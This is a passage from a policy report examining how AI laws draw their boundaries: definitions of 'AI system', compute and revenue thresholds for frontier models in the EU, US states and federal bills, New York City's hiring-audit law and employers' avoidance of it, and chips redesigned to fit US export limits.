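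Weitzel found that 32 of the 100 documents did not define AI at all, and that about a quarter of the jurisdictions surveyed used definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator. Bezerra and colleagues scored the OECD's two texts and five proposals from the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Brazil, and none passed. But a definition could fail by admitting a single kind of non-AI device, and the researchers decided beforehand which examples were AI. These results are good evidence that the definitions cover too much when read literally, but little evidence of how often a regulator would read them that way. It would be more useful to have several officials classify the same products separately and count how often they agreed.

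### How much the other terms narrow the law

Schuett concludes from failures like these that legislators should not use the term AI to set a law's scope. He judged existing definitions against six requirements and found that they clearly met only one, flexibility. They were over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise, and he thought it debatable whether they were understandable or practicable. Courts deal with vague words all the time, but Schuett argues that some words are vaguer than others, and that leaving the problem to judges changes only who has to solve it.

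He would name the technique, the use or the capability that creates the risk, preferably in combination. His example is a law on facial recognition systems for police use that are based on supervised learning, in which a computer learns from labelled examples. He acknowledges that each element has faults when used alone. A definition based on physical capability, for instance, covers both industrial robots and vending machines.

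Defenders of broad definitions usually argue that other terms narrow the law's scope. Aspen Digital found that terms such as "high-risk system", "deployer" and "consequential decision" often determine who has duties and when. The Commission makes the same point about the EU Act, under which the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements. So it may not matter much whether a thermostat is technically an AI system.

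Schuett had partly anticipated this. He called the word AI in the 2021 draft an "empty shell" because the list of techniques and the list of high-risk uses together set the scope. That was a fair description of the draft, but it no longer applies. Legislators later removed the list of techniques from the Act, so the definition itself now has to limit the scope as the list did.

The EU's later changes to the Act support the defence. In July 2026 it amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the definition of an AI system. Legislators instead narrowed "safety component", a term that partly determines which AI systems in regulated products are high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the result as a more safety-focused test.

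Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The regulation explains that the old wording risked extending the high-risk category too far, and that a function meant only for convenience or better performance does not qualify. Software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger would have a safety function, but software that sends the nearest lift to shorten the wait would not.

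This makes the test depend on purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Alabama's court gave sellers similar control when it let the taxable part of a sale depend on their invoices. Unlike Alabama, the EU limits that control by also counting any component whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever its stated purpose.

Companion terms can limit a law whose definition of AI covers too much, but they cannot extend it to products that the definition misses. If the hand-written asylum system is not AI, the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to it, even though deciding asylum claims is a high-risk use. In a law with good companion terms, a definition that is too broad is therefore safer than one that is too narrow, and the Commission's exclusions may do more harm than covering the thermostat would.

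### Inference and tangibility

Legislators chose both "tangible" and "infers" to describe a technical fact, although they cared about revenue when they wrote the first and danger to people when they wrote the second. Read literally, both words cover almost everything. Louisiana's court reasoned that any program on a disk is an arrangement of matter, and Weitzel's sundial counts as inferring the time.

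Narrower readings of "tangible" and "AI system" have relied on facts outside the product, so the classification could change while the product stayed the same. The Tennessee Supreme Court decided in 1976 that a bank's program was intangible partly because the bank could have received it by telephone. The European Commission considers how long people have used a method when it decides whether software is an AI system.

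The two tests differ in how easily a company can get around them. A software seller could replace a tape with a download and lose nothing. Nobody can replace a chatbot's learned parameters with handwritten rules and still have a working chatbot, so "infers" should be a stable test for the most capable systems. The test is much weaker for simple scoring formulas. A lender could fit one to past loans, round off the numbers and have a manager adopt them as company policy. Whether the formula still counted as AI would then depend on the lender's records of where the numbers came from.

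Whether a product counts as an AI system also usually matters less than whether a program counted as tangible. Once a court had called a program tangible, the buyer generally owed tax on it. Substantial duties apply to an AI system only if it also falls into a category such as high-risk, so the maker of a recipe chatbot has little reason to argue about whether it infers. The companies with a reason to argue are those that use simple methods for serious decisions, such as lending. If courts reach conflicting decisions about "infers", as they did about software tapes, the cases will probably involve methods of this kind.

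## Computing-power and revenue thresholds for frontier AI models

Nobody disputes that the largest language models infer, so laws aimed at the most dangerous ones need another way to identify them. Legislators have mostly used a threshold for training compute, and in the United States they have added one for the developer's revenue. These laws have a narrow purpose. California's SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must provide expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escape control.

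### The figures in force

The EU has the lowest compute threshold. Its AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category based on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones (Center for Data Innovation, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model equivalent to those above it.

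A separate figure of 10²³ FLOP indicates whether a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose at all. The small language model in the Commission's worked example, at about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, is just below that figure.

The Commission's guidelines also treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule applies to modifications that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that can't find out the original figure compares its compute with a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A business that adapts a large model to its own documents would normally use far less.

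California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks.

SB 53 divides developers into two tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic information when releasing it, such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year count as "large" frontier developers. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

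New York and Illinois use the same two figures. Both had enacted their laws by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* compared the three states. The duties differ somewhat. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours to report an incident, and Illinois requires large developers to hire outside auditors.

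The compute threshold still depends on a category, because SB 53 applies it only to foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A specialised biology model could therefore exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and remain outside the law, even though biological weapons are among the dangers listed in it. SB 53 also defines an AI model as a kind of system, a "machine-based system" that can "infer" how to generate outputs. The word "infer" caused much trouble in the EU.

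SB 53 is less clear about modified models than the EU's guidelines are. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and another fine-tunes it with 10²⁴. The resulting model exceeds the threshold, but the second company did less than 1 per cent of the computing. SB 53 covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, which suggests that the second company is exempt. However, the next paragraph of the statute counts the original training run towards the total without specifying who must have carried it out. Under the EU's one-third rule, the second company would clearly be exempt, because it used less than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the original compute.

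### What New York removed

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's law in two ways. To count as a frontier model, a model had to cost more than $100 million in compute as well as exceed the training threshold. The Act also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced both features with California's wording.

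The two changes worked in opposite directions. Removing the cost floor widened the law's scope, because a developer could no longer avoid coverage by training a model cheaply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the top speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at about 990 trillion FLOP per second in a common number format, and assumes that developers achieve 20 to 60 per cent of it. At 40 per cent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes roughly 70 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, that run costs about $140 million, which exceeds the cost floor, so the original Act would have covered any model above the computing threshold.

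But chips improve, and Epoch AI projects that the computing power a dollar buys will grow about 30% a year. The same run would therefore cost about $108 million after one year and $83 million after two. By then the original law would no longer have covered it, though the amended law still would.

Removing distilled models narrowed New York's law. Developers can now do one calculation for all three states, which saves them work, but New York removed the only one of these provisions written for small models trained on the outputs of dangerous large ones.

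### Which companies the federal proposals would cover

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but its members have proposed several, and their coverage differs more than the states' does. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, stays close to California's law. It uses the 10²⁶ threshold and, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the same $500 million revenue test for large developers. One important difference, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, is that a company with revenue of $50 million or less would not count as a frontier developer, however much compute it used.

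In July the two representatives put forward the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which keeps the compute threshold but changes the test for companies to one that adds up revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. The act has three tiers, and each carries the duties of the tiers below it. Developers in the lowest tier mainly have to publish reports on their models and report incidents. Large developers also need a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers must also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

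| Law or proposal | Compute line | Company test for stricter duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, rebuttable | None |
| California, New York, Illinois | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million last year |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10²⁶ FLOP, and revenue above $50 million | Revenue above $500 million last year |
| FRONTIER Act (July), large | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
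| FRONTIER Act (July), very large | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act can rank the same companies in opposite orders. Suppose two companies have each trained a frontier model. The first had revenue of $30 million last year and $60 million over three years, and spent $2 billion of its investors' money on AI. The second had revenue of $700 million last year and $1.5 billion over three years, and spent $800 million on AI. California would put the strict duties on the second company only, while the FRONTIER Act would put its middle tier of duties on the first company only.

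Spending seems a better guide than revenue to which companies could build something dangerous. A statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators, though the test also covers a heavily funded company that has barely begun to sell anything. But a developer must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and had no revenue would remain in the lowest tier.

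The drafters seem to have expected arguments about accounting. Under the July text, spending counts whether a company deducts it at once or over several years, so the choice between those treatments, which occupied many software buyers, would not matter here. But the spending must be "attributable to" AI development. A cloud company that rents out its chips by day and trains its own models on them at night would therefore still have to divide the cost, much as Medhost and its hospital customer had to divide a price.

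Revenue and spending tests need a rule on affiliates, or a company could move its model into a subsidiary with no sales. California counts any company under common control, "directly or indirectly". The definition in the FRONTIER Act mentions only control through an intermediary, so read literally, it would leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a slip, but tax lawyers look for slips like it.

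By early December, Congress had three newer proposals to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them mainly by the powers they would give the government. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast the capabilities of "frontier models" grow.

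According to Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the MONITOR Act targets "the most advanced" and most dangerous AI development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that another bill, which senators were working on in September, would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and that Reuters had named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. Both descriptions compare a model with its rivals. The EU's definition also starts with a comparison, but its legislators added a number so that developers could tell whether it covered their models.

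That certainty becomes more valuable as the government's powers grow. A company that wrongly thinks a reporting law does not apply to it will publish a document late, but the same mistake under a licensing law could lead it to release a model illegally.

### How many models are above the lines

The 10²⁶ figure comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation argues that neither this threshold nor the EU's has a strong technical basis. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's records is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. By June 2025, Rijo notes, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

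To project how fast these numbers will rise, Epoch AI estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from trends in spending, chip performance and the length of runs. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest roughly as they have been since 2010, and counted the models above each threshold. Two further scenarios use lower and higher figures for investment and for the number of models.

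| Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The main reason for the increase is that the compute used in the largest training run grows about 4.6-fold a year on the median trend. At that rate, the record in about 18 months will be ten times today's. By 2030, on Epoch AI's median projection, 10²⁶ FLOP will be an average amount for a notable model. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would delay the first models above it by only a year, and more than 100 models would still exceed it by 2030.

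These projections date from May 2025, and their range is wide. They also depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI counts training runs. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted each released version would get a higher number. The projections also cover only "notable" models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones. Of at least 324 models that had probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP, only 156 were notable.

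Still, 235 models could require fewer than 235 safety frameworks, because a company writes one framework for all its frontier models. The 33 models above the EU's line came from only 12 companies. The revenue test would reduce the number of frameworks further. Epoch AI left forecasting the number of developers to later work, although that number would be a better measure of a regulator's workload.

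### Equal ability on opposite sides of a line

Counting models is not enough to tell whether a threshold catches the right ones. As developers find better methods, they need less compute to reach the same ability. Epoch AI cites estimates of this improvement ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

Suppose a company trains a model today with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how much compute a rival needs to match that model on every task if it trains its own now, in a year or in two years.

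| When the rival trains its model | Slow improvement (1.8-fold a year) | Fast improvement (5.3-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| In one year | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| In two years | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |

After two years, the rival's model is below the American threshold on either estimate. If improvement is fast, it is also below the EU threshold, so only a decision by the Commission could bring it under the rules for systemic risk. The first model is still above both thresholds. If the first model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the rival's could too, but California requires only the first company to publish anything or report an incident.

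Whether this is a serious defect depends on what makes a model dangerous. One view is that the newest models are dangerous because nobody knows what they can do. After two years of use, most of what a model can do is known, and others have had time to prepare. In line with this view, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. On this view, the rival's model is no longer a frontier model, and the law doesn't need to cover it.

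On the other view, a model is dangerous if it can do certain things, whatever its rivals can do. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk fits this view better, because it refers to deaths and dollars. The definition excludes information only if people can also get it from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't defend its model by pointing out that another chatbot gives the same answers. California describes the danger in absolute terms but regulates only the leading models. The text in AGORA includes a finding by the legislature that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need another law.

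### Distillation and longer thinking

The rival in the example had to wait for better methods, but it could get there sooner through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the first model's answers. Suppose this takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation points out that a distilled model can inherit much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

The rival would probably escape both the American threshold and the EU's presumption. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses to modify an earlier foundation model, but a distilled model usually has its own parameters, so the larger model's training run would not seem to count. The Commission's guidelines also leave out the larger model's training. The Center also mentions pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters, and quantization, which stores them less precisely. These are less of a problem for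 the law because a compressed copy still gets its abilities from the original training run and probably remains covered.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's framework to cover its frontier models. If the company itself distils one of them into a smaller model, the smaller model may fall outside the framework, even though the company is still a large frontier developer.

New York's original approach would have closed this gap, but it could also have covered harmless models. A company might distil a frontier model simply to get a small, cheap program that sorts customers' emails, and that program may copy one narrow skill and nothing dangerous. A rule is therefore over-inclusive if it covers every distilled model and under-inclusive if it covers none. To separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones, regulators would have to assess what each model can do, and compute thresholds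 were meant to spare them that assessment.

Models can also use more compute when they answer. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before replying, and often does better with more of them. By the same reasoning as the short formula for training compute, producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters therefore uses about 10¹⁵ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, and about 10¹⁸ if it works through a million tokens first. A hundred million tasks of the longer kind would take 10²⁶ FLOP, which equals the American threshold, but none of this compute would count towards it because the threshold measures only training.

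SB 53 captures part of this change because it counts the compute developers use in reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. But two customers can get very different performance from the same model depending on how long they let it run. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Training compute therefore accounts for a shrinking part of a system's performance.

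### Compute, ability or company

Despite these problems, compute has practical advantages that its critics' alternatives lack. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider three practical criteria when it reviews the thresholds: whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria closely resemble the practical requirements Schuett set for legal definitions, and compute does well on the first two.

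Rijo describes compute as easy to count and hard to fake. This is true for a regulator that can demand records of chips and running time, but outsiders often have to guess. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP from less familiar companies, Epoch AI looked for test scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to have exceeded that threshold. This method estimates compute from ability, the reverse of the law's inference from compute to ability. If efficiency keeps improving, both estimates will become less accurate.

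The best objection to a compute threshold, as the two equally capable models illustrate, is that it can leave out a dangerous model while covering hundreds of larger, harmless ones. It also penalises a developer for using inefficient methods.

A capability test would treat the two models alike. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on the abilities that create the risks and update it regularly. Such a definition would also cover models that gain those abilities through distillation or longer reasoning, if testers let them run long enough.

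The main difficulty is timing, because a developer learns what a model can do only after training at least part of it. If the law requires secure storage of the model's parameters, the developer needs to know that before there is anything to steal. Somebody would also have to test all plausible models to find out which ones the law covered. Developers that choose and run the tests themselves could aim for a low score, much as carmakers adjusted their fuel-economy ratings to reach the better side of a notch. Disputed results would probably be expensive to settle, as the research credit's test of innovation led to expert testimony about eight projects at one bank.

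The third option is to regulate companies instead of models. A company's security and its readiness to report accidents affect everything it builds, so it makes sense to set duties for the company as a whole. Revenue and spending are easier to check than a model's ability because companies already keep audited accounts. A rule based on spending would also cover a large company that got its results through distillation or better methods. Under the American laws, however, a company's revenue or spending matters only if it has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

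But a company's size is a poor guide to what its model can do. California's finding about smaller companies applies here, because a small team that distils a dangerous model may have almost no revenue and modest costs. Any revenue threshold also creates a notch, with the incentives described earlier for shops and training runs. And a test based on the previous year's revenue reacts slowly. A company whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer under California's law until January 2028.

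These objections apply to using one measure for every purpose. Compute is best suited to deciding who must notify a regulator and test a model, because it is known early and a mistake at that stage has minor consequences. Test results could then determine which models need expensive precautions, and a company's size could determine how much auditing it can reasonably pay for. Like the definition of an AI system, the compute threshold is a first filter, so it should be set low and err towards covering too much. The American laws instead combine a high threshold with fairly light duties, so they risk missing a model in order to spare its developer some reporting.

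### Keeping the figures current

The EU has the strongest means of changing its threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower it through a delegated act, a measure that the European Parliament or the member governments can block. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Rijo still gave the threshold as 10²⁵ in October 2026.

Rebuttal adjusts the law one model at a time. As the largest training runs grow, a developer whose model was trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP can more easily argue that it is well behind the leaders. In Kaplow's terms, the EU has attached a standard to a rule. That is manageable for a handful of models, but if hundreds of developers filed rebuttals, changing the threshold would take less work. Rebuttal also fits better with the view that danger comes from novelty, because a model can leave the category when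 its rivals improve, even though its own abilities haven't changed.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the law's definitions. It must aim for a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models at the frontier, and for alignment with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes. The first aim would probably mean raising the computing-power threshold as training runs grow. It does not address the concern about older or smaller models that the legislature expressed in its findings. The draft Great American AI Act includes a similar yearly review, beginning in 2028.

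The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, after a review held at least every two years. The U.S. House bill directs the official to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to consider advances in algorithms. If algorithms improve, however, a model needs less compute to be equally dangerous, and keeping it covered would require a lower compute threshold. In the example of the two equally capable models, the official could exempt the first company by raising the thresholds but could not extend the law to the second.

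A legislature could also make the threshold move automatically by tying it to the largest known training run, for instance by covering any model trained with more than a tenth of that run's compute. On Epoch AI's median projection, about 11 notable models would exceed that threshold in 2030, or between 3 and 56 in the other scenarios, so the number would stay manageable. But a developer would have to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they usually keep secret. A company could plan a run in January that was above the threshold and find in June that a rival's larger run had raised the threshold past it.

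## How companies have responded to the boundaries of AI rules

New York City's law on hiring software applies only if an employer relies heavily enough on the software. Nobody outside the company can measure that reliance, whereas a developer can at least measure its own training compute. The law is also one of the few AI laws old enough for researchers to have studied how companies responded.

### Hiring software in New York City

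The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend job candidates. Since July 2023, employers that use such a tool have had to have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on their website and notify candidates. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, but federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination.

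These duties apply only if the employer uses the tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase in 2023 to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose three employers buy the same software and none lets it overrule a person. The weights below are invented.

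| Employer | Software score | Other criteria | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Interview 30%, experience 30% | Yes |
| Second | 40% | Interview 40%, experience 20% | No |
| Third | 40% | Recruiter's overall assessment 60% | No |

The software counts for 40 per cent of the decision in every case. The third employer may even decide exactly as the first does, since a recruiter's overall assessment could consist of an interview and a review of the candidate's experience. An employer can therefore leave the law's scope by describing its criteria differently, much as a software seller could lower a customer's tax by rewriting an invoice.

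Having a person make the final choice does not by itself exempt an employer from the audit. In one of the city's examples, an employer needs an audit even though it uses the tool only for early résumé screening. If software alone decides who gets an interview, the employer relies on it entirely at that stage. The case is harder when a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 ranked applications. The employer could argue that a person made every choice, even though the recruiter never saw the other 950 applications because of the ranking.

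According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. This overstates their legal freedom, because the three tests bind them and an official could find that an employer had applied the tests wrongly. In practice the claim is nearly true, because an employer that decides it is exempt does not have to tell anyone.

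### A search of 391 employers' websites

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were complying (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. They trained 155 students to search for audits and notices as a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

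| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no such jobs at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

An employer that posts no audit may be obeying the law or breaking it. The 253 employers that had jobs in the city but no visible audit could include some that used no such software, some that gave another criterion equal weight, and some that relied on the software and ignored the law. Suppose 100 of them used scoring software. Their websites would look the same whether none had broken the law, because all 100 gave the interview as much weight as the score, or all had, because they gave the score the most weight.

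Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They cannot calculate a violation rate because they do not know how many employers the law covered. They also list more ordinary explanations for a missing audit, such as an employer that was still looking for an auditor or had published its audit somewhere hard to find. The employers' replies revealed two audits that the students had missed. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because an employer may send the notice by email or mail.

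Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. All 23 may have been right, and with so few replies the proportion may not be typical. One of the other three had changed its conduct by not using hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Another company in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

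Employers also had a reason to hide a bad result. The fine can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could help the person suing. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios employers had published were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below that level. Some auditors said they had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If these accounts are accurate, those clients broke the law while accepting that it covered them, rather than claiming an exemption.

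*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, from July 2023 until November 2024, which found more audits: 44 reports covering 116 audits. It found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report put the share using applicant-tracking software above 98 per cent. The gap is suggestive but not conclusive, because some of that software merely stores applications, and the law covers only tools that score or sort people.

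### The city checks the companies that came forward

City officials could have learned more than the students, because they could ask an employer how it weighed its criteria. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

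The difference suggests that the city's checks were poor, but it doesn't help settle the law's scope. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 names came from lists of employers that had published audits. Officials were therefore checking companies that had mostly accepted that the law covered them, and the lists left out any employer that had wrongly declared itself exempt.

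The city replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because the city mainly waited for complaints, and 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. Rejected candidates would also struggle to know what to complain about, since they cannot see how much weight an employer gives to a score.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the state's auditors concluded that the department had that power. The city accepted most of the auditors' recommendations but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up its own process for finding violators. Timko and Schmidt predict tougher enforcement, but they have an interest in doing so because they work for a consultancy that sells these audits. WilmerHale, a law firm that sells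 no audits, also expects tougher enforcement. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published by the firm, describes a new commissioner with more staff and a new data-analysis division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

An official who wanted to tell exempt employers from those breaking the law could start by asking the software's sellers which employers have bought it. The official could then ask each buyer without a published audit for its criteria and weights, and when it adopted them. Weights that changed in the spring of 2023, just before enforcement began, would be much better evidence of avoidance than the lack of a published audit.

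### Chips designed to fit export limits

American limits on chip exports provide clearer evidence that a company redesigned a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) traces them to October 2022, when the bureau, part of the Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The main restriction covered chips that exceeded two limits. The first was 4,800 for processing performance, calculated roughly as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was 600 gigabytes a second for the speed at which the chip exchanged data with other chips.

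Nvidia's A100 chip reached both limits. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second. Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia had to lower only one. It began selling Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and later made a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800.

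It is hard to think of another reason for these products, since they appeared after the rule, were made for the market it affected, and had slower connections between chips, the feature it measured. The change also had a drawback, unlike the programming language that Sony put on its PlayStation 2 disc. Thousands of chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, so a slower connection makes them less useful. Even so, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which compared well with leading American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s.

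A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) stopped considering connection speed and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", which is performance divided by the chip's area. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density limit would capture the A800 and H800. Removing the connection speed test would have been enough to capture the A800, because its performance of 4,992 was already above the old limit.

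Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that the bureau set the density limit to prevent a different workaround, in which buyers simply use a larger number of smaller chips. A hypothetical chip with a performance of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. A maker could divide it into three chips with a performance of 1,600 each, well below the performance limit. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6, above the new limit of 5.92.

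The 2023 rule also created a second category for less powerful chips, as Baker McKenzie describes, and for some of them it began at a performance of 2,400. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose performance was about 2,370. The clusters of Japanese cars had similarly moved when Japan moved the steps in its fuel-economy standard. The H20 was a large chip with much of its computing power removed, but its fast memory made it useful for running models that were already trained. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had begun to require a licence for the H20 too.

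The next rule gave companies much less reason to redesign their chips again. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to export certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule in January 2026, so a new chip designed for the Chinese market cannot qualify. The exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications, and an independent American laboratory must test samples.

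These conditions deal with avoidance more directly than another technical limit would, but they don't make the limits stricter overall. The new performance figure is more than four times the 2022 figure, and the policy allows applications for Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the A800. The government had changed its mind about how much computing power China should be able to buy and how to measure it.

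A Chinese company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them in another country. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total performance of 12 million. With chips just below the January limit, a data centre would reach it with about 570 of them:

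12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 571

The rule adds together the chips in data centres that share work through a network, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by putting 300 chips in each of two linked buildings. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster suggested that operators consider separating the computing they provide to the affected customers from the rest. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had also warned its customers about the risk of serving Chinese clients. It is too early to know how many operators have changed anything.

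All the redesigned chips came from one company, which was protecting its sales in a very large market. The evidence shows that an AI company will make a product worse to satisfy a legal measurement if it would otherwise lose those sales. A developer has much less to gain from avoiding a law that requires it to publish a safety document.

### Europe lets providers classify their own systems

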